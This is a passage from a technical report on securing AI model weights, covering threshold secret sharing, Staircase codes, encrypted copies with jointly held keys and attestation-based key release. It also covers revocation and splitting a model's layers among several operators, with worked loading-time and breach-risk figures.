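In general, a host that reaches d custodians reads the fraction (k − z)/(d − z) of each share. In the running example, k is 3 and z is 2, so the fraction is 1/(d − 2). If the host reaches three custodians, it reads their entire shares, which takes 80 seconds. If it reaches four, it reads half of each share, 800 GB in total, in 40 seconds. If it reaches five, it reads a third of each share, 667 GB in total, in 27 seconds. Each custodian must still store a full 400 GB share.

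In any perfectly secret scheme, five custodians must send at least 667 GB in total to reconstruct the 400 GB of weights. The data sent by any two custodians must reveal nothing about the weights, so the other three must send at least 400 GB between them. Each custodian therefore sends at least 133 GB on average.

With ordinary Shamir shares, having all five custodians take turns sending, instead of only three, cuts the loading time from 80 seconds to 48. The Staircase code cuts it further, to 27. The table compares the four schemes, all of which let any three of the five custodians rebuild the weights.

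| Scheme | Each custodian stores | Loading from three | Loading from five | What two custodians learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir | 400 GB | 80 s | 48 s | Nothing |
| Staircase | 400 GB | 80 s | 27 s | Nothing |
| Ramp with z = 1 | 200 GB | 40 s | 24 s | One equation for each pair of weights |
| Encryption and dispersal | 133 GB | 27 s | 16 s | Nothing, unless they can break the cipher |

These times cover only the transfer. The host also has to combine what it receives, which means processing 25 GB every second to keep up with five custodians. Bitar and El Rouayheb count bytes instead of seconds, so their results don't show whether a host could process data that fast. If it decoded more slowly than the data arrived, encryption and dispersal would probably be slowed least, since the host would have only 400 GB to process instead of 667 or 1,200.

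### Waiting for slow custodians

Staircase codes also help when some custodians are slow. Let T_(d) be the moment at which the d-th fastest custodian would finish sending its whole share. With ordinary secret sharing, the host waits for k whole shares:

T_SS = T_(k).

With a Staircase code it can stop as soon as any number of custodians have sent enough:

T_SC = min over d from k to n of (k − z)/(d − z) · T_(d).

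Suppose the five custodians would need 60, 70, 80, 90 and 150 seconds to send their whole shares. Ordinary secret sharing finishes after 80 seconds, when the third share is complete. With a Staircase code, the host needs only half a share from each of four custodians, which takes 45 seconds, or a third from each of five, which takes 50 seconds. It therefore finishes after 45 seconds, without waiting for the slowest custodian. The host doesn't have to decide in advance how many custodians to rely on, because they all send their shares in the same order and it stops them when it has enough.

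To make this possible, the dealer cuts each share into equal sub-shares. With five custodians, k = 3 and z = 2, each share has six sub-shares, and the host reads two from each of five custodians, three from each of four, or all six from each of three. With 20 custodians and the same k and z, each share needs more than 12 million sub-shares. Bitar and colleagues therefore also describe a version that works only for a few values of d, and they found by simulation that limiting the code to values near the best one adds little to the wait.

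In the previous section's delay model, one server takes 80 seconds on average, and half of that is random. Under this model, the mean wait is 71 seconds for ordinary shares and at most 44 seconds for Staircase codes. Encrypted and dispersed pieces would take 24 seconds, the same as coded fragments without secrecy.

The flexible code in the Amazon test was a Staircase code, and its 59% saving was relative to ordinary secret sharing. The coordinating machine was in Virginia and the four workers were in Ohio, and any two workers were enough to recover the result. The 66% prediction is for workers with almost no random delay, where the saving comes almost entirely from reading a third of each share. When Bitar and colleagues used the delays they had measured, the model predicted a saving of only 39%. In other tests, the model overestimated the saving. For a smaller matrix it predicted 42 to 43%,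 but three runs on different days achieved 42, 30 and 25%.

The researchers attribute the mismatch partly to download times. For large pieces of work, download times fell more than proportionally as size decreased, which made Staircase codes perform better than predicted. For small pieces, the overhead of sending many separate results offset some of the gain. The model therefore predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but its percentages are only rough. *Minimizing Latency for Secure Distributed Computing* (2017), an earlier paper by the same researchers, had predicted a 40% saving for four workers whose delays were entirely random.

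The saving fell to 42% with ten workers and 32% with twenty. In those tests, responses from half of the workers were enough to recover the result, but z stayed at 1, so the host had to read almost half of each share even when every worker responded. The test with four workers is the closest comparison to the 3-of-5 example, because the host reads only a third of each share in both.

Even that test timed calculations on the shares, not loading. The coordinator sent each worker a list of numbers, the worker multiplied its share of a large matrix by them, and the coordinator combined the results. This works because multiplying by a fixed list preserves the equations that link the shares. The workers returned results much smaller than their shares, but a host that loads weights has to receive the stored data, so the percentages do not carry over to loading.

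The fractions and the secrecy do apply to stored weights, because Bitar and El Rouayheb designed Staircase codes for reading stored secrets. The codes minimise both the amount each server reads from its disk and the amount it sends. This matters for weights, since a slow disk can hold up a transfer as much as a slow network can. However, the Amazon tests compared the codes with a scheme in which each worker had to finish an entire share. Staircase codes would save less time compared with a host that took turns among ordinary Shamir shares.

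### What a sixth custodian adds

With perfect secrecy against any group smaller than the threshold, z is k − 1, and loading from all n custodians takes

M / (b · (n − k + 1))

seconds, where b is the speed of each custodian. For 3-of-5 this is 400/(5·3), or 27 seconds. If a sixth custodian joins and the threshold rises to four, the time is still 27 seconds, because n and k have both grown by one. If the threshold stays at three, the time falls to 20 seconds, but the number of trios that can obtain the weights doubles. A perfectly secret threshold scheme can therefore use the new custodian to gain speed or to avoid widening access, but not both.

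Encryption and dispersal don't have this limitation. With a 4-of-6 threshold, each custodian stores 100 GB, and six custodians deliver the model in about 13 seconds instead of 16. No new group gains access as long as the developer encrypts the weights with a new key and the custodians destroy their old key shares. The only drawback is that secrecy becomes computational instead of perfect, which seems a good trade for the extra speed for most developers.

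### Altered shares

A faulty or dishonest custodian might return a different share from the one it received. If custodian 2 in the small example sends 5 instead of 1, the calculation with the first three custodians' shares gives 3·2 − 3·5 + 4 = −5, which is 8 modulo 13. The host gets 8 instead of 7, and nothing in the calculation indicates an error.

The custodian could even choose the size of the error. It knows the host will multiply its share by −3, so adding 4 to the share raises the weight by 1, even if the custodian doesn't know the weight. An attacker could use this to damage a model, but would probably need to know more about the weights than a single share reveals to plant a particular behaviour.

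One defence is to read more shares than necessary. If four shares don't lie on the same quadratic, at least one is wrong. With all five, the host can also correct one false share by finding the quadratic that passes through the other four. Only one quadratic can pass through four of the five shares, because two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. Krawczyk attributes the first method of this kind to McEliece and Sarwate. It works even if up to a third of the custodians cheat, however much computing power they have. In the running example, however, the host would have to read all 2,000 GB, which takes 80 seconds.

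Short fingerprints, called hashes, are more efficient. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same value. In Bellare and Rogaway's description of the robust version of Krawczyk's scheme, the dealer hashes each custodian's file piece together with its key share, then distributes all five hashes so that they survive tampering. The simplest way is to give every custodian a copy of all five. The host accepts a hash only if at least three custodians report it, discards any piece that doesn't match its hash, and rebuilds the weights from the others.

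This scheme can withstand two dishonest custodians out of five, because the three honest ones are enough to supply the weights and outvote the other two. Krawczyk notes that, in general, a majority must be honest. If the host contacts only three custodians and one lies, only two will agree on the hashes, so the host has to ask a fourth and load another piece.

Five hashes of 32 bytes add only 160 bytes to what each custodian stores. But with a single hash for a 133 GB piece, the host can't check the piece until all of it has arrived. The developer could instead hash each 256 MB block. The lists of hashes would still take up less than 100 KB, and the host could switch to another custodian after the first bad block.

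The developer could also sign each piece with a private key, and the host could check the signature with the matching public key. Krawczyk objects that this requires a system for managing public keys, reveals who the dealer is, and needs time stamps to stop a custodian from returning an old piece with a valid signature. These objections matter less for a model developer, whose identity is no secret and who can include a version number in what it signs. Signing a hash of the finished weights would be simpler, but it would show only that something was wrong, not which custodian was responsible, and the host might have to try all ten sets of three pieces to find one that worked.

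Hashes can leak information. Bellare and Rogaway found an attack on the robust scheme when the encryption is a one-time pad, in which the dealer adds a random key as long as the message. A thief who has breached one custodian guesses the message and subtracts it from the encrypted data, which gives a candidate for the key. The thief can then use that candidate and the stolen key share to calculate what another custodian's key share would be, hash it together with the encrypted data, and confirm the guess if the result matches the stored hash.

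Ordinary ciphers prevent this, because someone who knows both a message and its encrypted form still can't work out the key. Bellare and Rogaway proved the scheme sound for threshold sharing with such ciphers, although their proof treats the hash function as ideally random. They also describe a variant that replaces the hashes with commitments, which include fresh randomness and so can't be used to test guesses.

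The same problem affects hashes of ordinary Shamir shares. A thief with two shares could guess part of the weights, calculate the resulting third share, and check it against the hash. If the dealer had hashed every byte separately, 256 guesses would be enough for each one. With blocks of 256 MB, the thief would have to guess an entire block correctly, which is infeasible unless those weights are already public. The secrecy is still no longer perfect, so a developer who chose Shamir shares for perfect secrecy should use commitments or signatures that do not reveal a hash.

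### Where the shares come together

Shamir imagined a company that signs its cheques digitally. Any three executives insert their cards into a device, which assembles the signing key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key. He argued that the device doesn't need protection against inspection because it contains no secret between uses. But it holds the whole key while signing, so someone who had tampered with the device beforehand could copy the key.

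A host that loads a model is a reconstruction point for as long as it runs, because it needs the weights for every token and can't destroy them after a moment's use. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to disguise the layout of weights in GPU memory, describes how exposed such hosts can be: providers serve models from rented accelerators, shared data centres and sites in many places, and the same weights stay in use for millions of requests.

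The host remains in the access structure whatever threshold, share size or code is chosen. To remove it, the custodians would have to run the model on their shares without ever combining them, which makes every token slower to compute.

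## Encrypted copies with a key held by several parties

In Krawczyk's scheme, the same five custodians hold the encrypted weights and the shares of the key. A developer can instead put a full encrypted copy of the model on as many servers as it likes and divide only the key, a few dozen bytes, among a small group of key holders. The number of servers then determines the loading speed, and the key holders control who can read the weights. RAND already lists encryption of weights at rest and in transit among its controls, so the new element is dividing the key among several holders.

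In the running example, suppose five storage servers each hold all 400 GB in encrypted form. Five other custodians each hold a share of a 256-bit key, and any three of them can rebuild it. If each key holder has a 5% chance of being breached, a thief has a 0.12% chance of obtaining the key. The thief also needs an encrypted copy, which would lower the chance to 0.03%, but the developer shouldn't rely on the lower figure because the thief may have copied the file years earlier.

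Adding a sixth storage server, or even a hundredth, does not change the 0.12% risk. With a hundred servers, a thief has a 99.4% chance of breaching at least one, but would get only encrypted data. More servers therefore increase speed without creating another group that can obtain the weights. Encryption and dispersal can achieve this too, but only if the developer raises the threshold and re-encrypts the weights whenever a custodian joins. Full encrypted copies take 2,000 GB of storage in total, compared with 667 GB for dispersal.

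### Loading an encrypted copy

NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* lists three ways to deliver encrypted weights to a protected machine: in its software image, on attached encrypted storage, or from a separate service after the machine starts. The separate service suits parallel loading best, because the host can divide the download among several servers, as it can with unencrypted copies.

The developer can encrypt the file in blocks, so that the host can decrypt the first ones while the rest are still arriving. If R is the rate at which data arrive, D is the rate at which the host can decrypt them, and the key arrives after t seconds, then

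loading time = max(M/R, t + M/D).

Suppose ten processor cores each decrypt 4 GB/s, a plausible speed for processors with built-in instructions for AES, the standard cipher. D is then 40 GB/s. If the key arrives after one second, five servers deliver the model in 16 seconds, the same as with plain copies. The key could take up to six seconds to arrive without causing a delay. With eight servers, the transfer would take 10 seconds, so a one-second wait for the key would lengthen loading to 11 seconds.

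Each block can also carry a short tag that reveals any alteration, a method called authenticated encryption. *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a public review draft from the American research organisation MITRE, applies this method to the integrity of model weights. The tags serve the same purpose as the block hashes described earlier, but encrypted copies need only one honest storage server, while dispersed pieces need at least three.

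### How a machine obtains the key

Current systems release keys through a key broker, a service that gives a decryption key only to a machine that meets stated conditions. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the process for containers, which are packaged programs that run in isolation from one another. Before a key is released, the developer signs the software that will run the model, encrypts the weights and writes the release policy. The companies that supply and operate the platform register the measurements that an approved machine should produce. If several key holders replaced the single broker, a release would go as follows.

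1. The machine starts in a hardware-isolated mode and requests the key. Each key holder replies with a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once.
2. The machine's processor and GPUs produce signed reports of their firmware, settings and software. These reports include the challenges and a public transport key, whose private half stays inside the machine.
3. Each key holder checks the signatures and compares the reports with its policy. It refuses if, for example, the firmware is unexpected, a security feature is off or the maker has revoked a certificate.
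4. At least three of the five key holders approve.
5. Each one that approves encrypts its share with the transport key, which seals the share to that machine.
6. The machine opens the shares, rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

The challenge stops an attacker from reusing an old, once-valid report. The signed report contains the transport key, so an attacker can't forward a genuine report from an approved machine and substitute another key to have the shares sent elsewhere.

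The key holders need this evidence because the host's operator controls the software that creates the protected machine. The GPU also needs its own check, according to *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for proving facts about models and datasets. A protected virtual machine has to obtain a signed token from the GPU to confirm that it has the expected configuration.

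### Where a single party can still get the key

NVIDIA's process has one broker and no step in which several parties approve. A developer could require the broker to collect votes from three of five parties before it releases the key. However, if the broker holds the whole key, anyone who takes control of the broker can get the key without the votes. A 3-of-5 rule changes who can get the key only if each of the five parties holds a share and nobody holds the complete key.

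Who can read the weights also depends on where the broker runs. In NVIDIA's version for virtual machines, last updated in June 2026, the developer sends the key and its release policy to a key-management system on the customer's premises. If the customer's administrators can extract keys from that system or change its policy, the customer can read the weights without anyone else's help, and the developer doesn't have the exclusive control that NVIDIA describes. With a 3-of-5 threshold, the customer could hold one share on site and still need two outside parties.

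NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns roles with this risk in mind. The platform operator must not hold model keys or readable weights. The supplier of the confidential-computing software must not hold production keys unless it explicitly runs a trusted key-release service.

Separate key holders may still depend on the same attestation service to judge the evidence. A draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, treats a key broker as a "relying party", meaning it acts on attestation results. Someone who controlled a shared attestation service could approve their own machine and receive shares from all five key holders without breaching any of them. Each key holder should therefore check the evidence itself, preferably with different software from the others.

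The signature on the approved software carries a similar risk. If every key holder accepts whatever the developer signs, a thief with the developer's signing key could submit a program that loads the weights and sends them out. The program would run on genuine hardware and pass every check. To prevent this, at least three key holders could review each new version and add its measurement to their own policies. The review takes time, but only once per version, so it doesn't delay each launch.

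### Rebuilding the key or decrypting jointly

The three key holders could send their shares to a broker, which would rebuild the key and pass it on. This would make the broker another party able to decrypt the weights alone. Encrypting the shares so that only the receiving machine can read them avoids this, since that machine will hold the readable weights anyway. But the machine could then decrypt everything else encrypted with that key, the disadvantage Krawczyk noted.

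A developer can limit the damage with two layers of keys. It encrypts each version of the model with a new data key, encrypts that data key with a master key, and stores the encrypted data key beside the weights. Each key holder has a share of the master key only. In threshold decryption, the holders use their shares to decrypt the data key without reassembling the master key, which avoids the reassembly problem that Brandão and colleagues described.

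ElGamal encryption, a standard public-key method, shows how this works. Suppose the private master key is 7 and the five key holders have the shares 2, 1, 4, 11 and 9 from the earlier example. The arithmetic on shares is still modulo 13, but the encryption is modulo 53, where the powers of 16 repeat every 13 steps. The public key is 49, the remainder when 16⁷ is divided by 53.

To encrypt a data key of 5, the developer picks a random number, say 2, and calculates

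16² = 44, 49² = 16, and 5 · 16 = 27.

It stores 44 and 27 beside the weights. The 16 is a mask that hides the data key, and the developer discards it along with the random 2. Anyone with the master key could recover the mask as 44⁷. Instead, the first three key holders each raise 44 to the power of their own share:

44² = 28, 44¹ = 44, and 44⁴ = 42.

The host combines the results with the same multipliers as before (3, −3 and 1), which now serve as exponents:

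28³ · 44⁻³ · 42 = 16.

The host then divides 27 by 16 modulo 53, which gives 5, the data key. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can feasibly work out a key holder's share from the result it sends. If one key holder sends a false result, the host gets the wrong data key. The tag on the first block of weights reveals the error, and the host can try a different trio.

The calculation involves only short numbers, so it should add little to the time spent sending messages over the network. Decrypting all 400 GB this way would be far slower, so the key holders decrypt only the data key with it.

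Once the host has the data key, it can read that version of the model, just as it could if it had rebuilt a key from shares. Threshold decryption protects the developer's other models and versions. A developer could get the same protection by splitting a separate key for each version, but it would have to distribute new shares each time. Threshold decryption is therefore most useful to a developer that releases many versions and makes little difference to one that guards a single model.

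### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for controlling the release of model keys. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, WCM consists of a preview specification, a Python toolkit and a public test suite. It is meant for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure. A contract can restrict what such a customer does with the weights, but the developer has no technical way to enforce the contract once the weights leave its data centre.

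Under WCM, the developer signs the conditions that a machine must meet, and the weights stay encrypted until the machine proves that it meets them. The exchange closely follows the steps above. The evidence ties together a single-use challenge, a measurement of the running software and a transport key, and the broker seals the decryption key to that launch. As Help Net Security describes it, WCM has a single key broker, so a developer who wanted three of five parties to agree would have to add that separately.

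The test suite has 91 checks in four levels, with 32, 37, 12 and 10 checks respectively. They test the protocol's logic with artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the model's software in a single ordinary Python process, with artificial evidence and a placeholder key. Passing all 91 checks shows that the code makes the right decisions about artificial evidence. Establishing that a real machine's evidence is sound requires a separate test on the hardware the developer plans to use. The checks also don't measure how well the broker's operator guards the key.

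OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds, and that two independent builds of the toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files. The matching output is good evidence of consistency, but both builds could share the same security flaw.

Corvex (2026), which provides GPU infrastructure, says that its product makes weights readable only in the GPU's protected memory, never in system memory, and calls this protection "a certainty". NVIDIA, whose GPUs Corvex uses, says that the weights are also readable in the CPU's protected memory. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds that the design doesn't prevent vulnerabilities in the application, so an attacker could exploit a flaw in approved software to read the weights after a valid key release. Physical attacks have also broken the protections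 of such hardware, and Help Net Security notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether someone has extracted the signing key.

Corvex exchanges keys using ML-KEM, a method designed to resist quantum computers. With many of the usual methods, an eavesdropper could record the message that carries the key, keep one of the many copies of the encrypted weights, and wait for a quantum computer able to break the key exchange. A 256-bit cipher would probably withstand such a computer. Corvex argues that weights may stay valuable for decades, which seems doubtful, but the precaution should add little time because it involves only a short message.

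### Automatic and human approval

Software can check the evidence and send the shares in about a second, as the example has assumed so far. A developer might instead want people to approve each launch. Suppose that each approver needs at least two minutes to open and read a request, and that other work adds a random delay averaging ten minutes. If five people receive the request together, the delay model used earlier for slow servers gives

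mean wait for k approvals = 2 + 10 · (H₅ − H_(5−k)) minutes.

| Approvals needed | Mean wait | Chance that a thief breaches enough key holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.0 min | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 6.5 min | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 9.8 min | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 14.8 min | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 24.8 min | 0.00003% |

With three approvals, the key arrives after about 590 seconds, and the host finishes decrypting 10 seconds later. It would finish at the same time with only one storage server, because the 80-second transfer would end long before the key arrived. The extra servers therefore save no time when people must approve each launch.

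The table also assumes that all five people are on duty. If each works eight hours a day and their shifts are independent, at least three are on duty together only 21% of the time. A developer would need a rota that always has three people available.

It is probably better to have people approve launches in advance. Three of the five could agree that a certain version may run on up to 20 machines in the coming week, and software could then release the key to each machine that passes the checks. Restarts and ordinary bursts of demand would not have to wait for a person, but new versions and unplanned expansion still would. The disadvantage is that nobody looks at each request. A person is unlikely to find a technical fault that the software missed, but might notice that nobody had planned a launch at a particular site.

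### Keeping the key to avoid the wait

A developer can also avoid repeated approvals by caching the key so that a machine can reuse it after a restart. If a machine restarts four times a day and needs three human approvals each time, it spends about 40 minutes a day waiting. A cached key that stays valid for 24 hours cuts this to about 10 minutes.

While the machine is running the model, caching the key adds no new group to the access structure, because the machine already has the weights. Keeping the key after the model stops running extends the time during which a breach would expose the weights. A machine that serves the model for two hours a day but keeps the key all day is exposed for 12 times as long as one that keeps the key only while serving.

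The key is also much easier to steal than the weights. If a host can send out only 1 MB per second, an attacker inside it would need more than four and a half days to send 400 GB. The same attacker could send a 32-byte key almost instantly and use it on an encrypted copy obtained elsewhere. Hosts should therefore erase the data key as soon as they finish loading the weights, and storage servers should still restrict who can download the encrypted copy. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires systems to keep model keys out of any storage that the host's operator can see, but this doesn't help against an attacker inside the protected machine.

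A cache shared by many hosts is worse. If a nearby server keeps the key and gives it to any approved machine without asking the key holders, whoever controls that server can decrypt the model alone. One such server with a 5% chance of a breach raises the risk from 0.12% to 5.1%. Five of them, one in each region, raise it to 22.7%, slightly more than the risk with five plain copies of the weights. A regional cache with its own threshold would avoid this but would need several independent custodians in each region.

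Machines already serving the model can have the same effect as a cache. In the fast loading systems described earlier, a new machine copies readable weights directly from one of them, so it never requests the key. A developer who wants the key holders to control every launch has to prohibit such copying or make the sending machine get their approval first.

### Revocation

The key holders can revoke a machine's access by refusing its future requests. WCM lets a developer withdraw access if the agreed conditions change, and NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* covers emergency disablement of key release. With a 3-of-5 threshold, three key holders have to refuse, because if only two do, the other three can still release the key. A 4-of-5 threshold needs only two refusals, so a higher threshold makes a release easier to stop and the key harder to steal.

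The key holders can't stop a machine that has already decrypted the weights by refusing to release the key, since the machine no longer needs it. Encrypting the model again with a new key doesn't help either, because the old key still opens the old encrypted copies and the developer can't be sure that everyone has deleted them. Revoking access can still keep a former customer from obtaining the next version.

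A developer can extend its control by making the approved software attest again at fixed intervals and erase the weights if the key holders refuse. MITRE's draft includes a policy for setting such intervals. If the interval is ten minutes, a refusal takes effect after five minutes on average. This works only while the software behaves as approved, and it cannot erase weights that a thief has already copied elsewhere.

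Repeated checks also mean that every running copy of the model stops if the key holders are unreachable for longer than the interval between checks. Without the checks, an outage would only prevent new launches. If each of the five key holders is available 99% of the time, there are only about five minutes a year in total when fewer than three are available. A single broker with the same availability would be down for more than three and a half days a year. Short intervals are therefore more practical when several parties share the key than with one broker.

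## Giving each operator a readable part of the model

Key holders lose control of a machine once it has decrypted the weights. A developer can avoid putting all the decrypted weights on one machine by giving each of several operators a different part of the model and never combining the parts. An operator is a custodian that both stores and runs its part. Every request then needs all the operators, so any one of them can stop the model by switching off its part.

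Each operator can read its own part because it does ordinary arithmetic on those weights. With five operators, k is 5 and z is 0, as with five plain fragments, but no receiving host holds everything. A thief has a 0.00003% chance of breaching all five operators, whereas any arrangement with a receiving host has at least the 5% risk that the host is breached.

### Dividing by layers or within them

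A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers that transform it. Suppose the 400 GB model in the running example has 80 layers of equal size. In pipeline division, each of the five operators holds 16 consecutive layers, or 80 GB. The first operator runs layers 1 to 16 and sends the resulting vector to the second, which runs layers 17 to 32, and so on. The last operator chooses the next token and sends it to the first, which needs it to start on the following token.

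In tensor division, each operator holds a fifth of every layer. Suppose a small part of a layer calculates 3x + 4y from two numbers in the vector. One operator holds the 3 and another holds the 4. If x is 2 and y is 5, they calculate 6 and 20 at the same time, but they have to add these results to get 26 before either can continue. A standard layer needs two such exchanges. The first follows the attention step, which relates the token to earlier ones, and the second follows the feed-forward step, which processes the token by itself.

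Either way, the operators load their parts in parallel, in 16 seconds instead of 80. The two methods differ in how long each token then takes. If a message takes ℓ seconds to arrive, s operators share the model and it has L layers, then

added time per token = s · ℓ for pipeline division, and

added time per token = 2 · L · ℓ for tensor division.

| Time for one message | Pipeline, five operators | Tensor, 80 layers |
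|---|---|---|
| 0.01 ms (within a rack) | 0.05 ms | 1.6 ms |
| 1 ms (within a city) | 5 ms | 160 ms |
| 20 ms (between distant sites) | 100 ms | 3.2 s |

Within a rack, tensor division is often faster overall, because all five operators work on each token at once. With 20 ms links, a 500-token answer takes 50 seconds longer with pipeline division and 27 minutes longer with tensor division. This delay cancels out the 64 seconds saved in loading after 640 tokens with pipeline division and after 20 with tensor division. More bandwidth would barely help, since most of the delay comes from the distance each small message travels.

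*PipeAxes* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calculates similar delays for real models. If a message and its reply together take 30 ms, tensor division would add 2.16 seconds per token for a Qwen3 model with 36 layers and 3.84 seconds for one with 64. Separate organisations would therefore have to divide a model by layers. Each could still use tensor division among the GPUs at its own site.

As under any 5-of-5 rule, the model is unavailable 4.9% of the time. Giving each part to two operators, ten in all, cuts this to 0.05%. It also raises a thief's chance of obtaining the whole model to 0.0009%, and of obtaining at least one readable part from 22.6% to 40%. No single operator can then stop the model, because both holders of a part would have to refuse.

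### Speed over the internet

Early systems of this kind ran public models on volunteers' computers, so they had no weights to protect. One of them, Petals, ran the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM at roughly one token per second, according to *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026). *Parallax* (2025) improved the scheduling of requests across volunteers' GPUs and cut the delay for the slowest 1% of requests by a factor of up to 2.6 compared with other decentralised systems.

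In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how Petals spends its time on newer hardware. They ran LLaMA-30B on three GPUs in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, with 32 requests processed together. Each step produced one token per request and spent 57.9 ms, or 56.6% of its time, on the network. A step therefore took about 102 ms, compared with about 57 ms in a single data centre.

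Distance probably caused little of that delay. The vectors for 32 requests came to 416 KB at each boundary, and sending them over the two links, which ran at 331 and 76.5 megabits per second, takes about 54 ms in total. A single request would probably have spent less than 10 ms on the network. But the three states are close together, and operators on different continents would face much longer delays even for a single request.

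Guo and colleagues tested a longer delay by connecting two computers through software that imitates a slow link. They divided an 8-billion-parameter model between the computers, and a message and its reply took 30 ms. In three tests with different link speeds or a different order of GPUs, 95% of requests averaged at most 86 to 94 ms per token, depending on the test. A larger model split into four parts was about as fast, but the four parts ran on the same two computers, so its messages probably crossed the slow link no more often than the smaller model's.

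Long prompts also need bandwidth, because a vector for every token of the prompt has to cross every boundary before the answer can begin. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a 32,000-token prompt comes to about 520 MB, which takes 17 seconds to send at 250 megabits per second. Guo and colleagues compressed the vectors to about an eighth of their size, which would cut the transfer to just over 2 seconds. The compression raised the model's score on a general-knowledge test by 0.06 percentage points and lowered its score on a mathematics test by 0.46.

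Real connections also lose data. When the simulated link lost three packets in a thousand, output over a single connection fell from 189 tokens per second to 42. Using several connections at once and sending urgent messages twice raised it to 90.

Operators can reduce the number of crossings through speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Suppose that B requests run together, each with c candidate tokens, that a vector occupies v bytes, that links carry w bytes per second, and that the large model accepts a tokens per pass. Adapting the time model of Chen and colleagues gives

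network time per token = s · (ℓ + B · c · v / w) / a.

In the running example, the second term is negligible for a single request, because links of 5 GB/s carry a few vectors almost instantly. If the model accepts three tokens per pass, the added time falls from 100 ms to 33 ms per token. Chen and colleagues ran many requests together over much slower links, so the extra candidates added more time than the avoided crossings saved. Their system used speculative decoding in a data centre but switched it off at every internet speed they tested, from 500 to 20 megabits per second.

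### What a missing part is worth

A thief who breaches four of the five operators still lacks 16 layers, but might be able to train replacements. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) studied how hard this would be in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*. They wanted two or more parties to share a model that none could train or use unless all agreed to each step. In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice sends Bob the output of her layer. He finishes the calculation, works out how the weights should change, and sends back what she needs to update hers. Cryptography could enforce the same rule, but the researchers judged it far too slow for training large networks.

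They assumed that the attacker has everything except the missing weights, including all the training data. Training normally starts at some error L₀ and reaches a best error L\*. For a fraction α of that improvement, the target is

L_α = α · L\* + (1 − α) · L₀,

and the hardness of completing the model is

hardness(α) = the lowest, over all retraining methods, of the expected value of (retraining steps to reach L_α) / (original steps to reach L_α).

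A hardness of 0 means the attacker can replace the missing part without any training, and a hardness of 1 means the stolen part saves no training. The value can't exceed 1 because the attacker can always ignore the stolen weights and train a model from scratch.

To estimate it, they trained a model, replaced the weights in one layer or block with random numbers, and retrained it using two main methods, adjusting either all the weights or only the new ones. AlexNet and ResNet50 classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. A3C and Rainbow learn to play Atari games, and IMPALA learns tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments. The table gives the typical amount of retraining needed for each layer, as a range across layers, using the method that needed less.

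| Model | Cost to recover half the improvement | Cost to recover all of it |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6–18% | 39–44% |
| ResNet50 | 2–9% | 34–36% |
| A3C | 6–42% | 11–66% |
| Rainbow, without saved experience | 49–58% | 70–71% |
| Rainbow, with saved experience | 25–34% | 39–52% |
| IMPALA | 28–62% | 39–51% |

The game-playing models were generally harder to repair, probably because they learn from their own play and a damaged model produces poor training data. When the attacker also had records of games played by the intact Rainbow model, full repair took much less training.

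The number of missing weights had surprisingly little effect on how much training it took to replace them. In A3C, replacing a layer with 93% of the weights took 33% of the original training, while replacing the layer that first processes the image, with 0.6% of the weights, took 66%. A developer therefore can't judge the protection by how many gigabytes each operator holds.

If a model cost $78 million to train, as GPT-4 reportedly did, a hardness of 40% would mean that repairing it cost about $31 million. That would deter many thieves but not a well-funded state or company. The measured values are only upper bounds, because hardness is defined by the best possible retraining method and the researchers tried only a few. If someone found a better method, a model that operators had already divided would cost less to repair.

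Some evidence suggests that a better method would have been easy to find. For every AlexNet layer, recovering 90% of the improvement took exactly half the original number of steps. The researchers had scheduled a sharp cut in the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, after 60,000 steps in the original training and after 30,000 in retraining. The ratio of one half probably reflects this schedule rather than the difficulty of replacing any particular layer.

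A thief who controls the operators on both sides of a missing part can also see what goes into it and what comes out. Every request then supplies examples for training a replacement. Training on these examples should be much easier than learning the missing layers from the model's final errors. Martic and colleagues mention this kind of attack but did not test it.

However, these studies removed one layer or block at a time, while a thief in the running example would lack at least 16 layers, or 64 after breaching only one operator. Replacing that many should cost more, so the cost for a divided language model can't be inferred directly from the results for single layers.

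Tensor division may offer weaker protection. Martic and colleagues expected that a model missing some weights from every layer would be easy to repair, because dropout, a common training technique, already teaches networks to work with random pieces missing. They did not test this either. If they are right, tensor division between distant operators would be slower and less secure than pipeline division.

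### Making stolen pieces stop fitting together

A thief who can't breach all the operators at once might breach them one at a time and collect the parts over several months. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) addresses this threat for models that strangers train and run together, where an attacker can leave and rejoin under new names until it has held every part. The researchers work at Pluralis Research, which wants participants to earn money from such a model, and they could not if any one of them could leave with a copy of the whole model.

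The method changes every part at regular intervals without changing what the whole model calculates. Suppose one operator's part ends by multiplying a number by 2 and the next operator's part begins by multiplying it by 3, so together they multiply it by 6. The two operators agree on a random number, say 5. The first multiplies its weight by 5 to get 10, and the second divides its weight by 5 to get 0.6, so together they still multiply by 6. At the next change they use 4, and the weights become 40 and 0.15.

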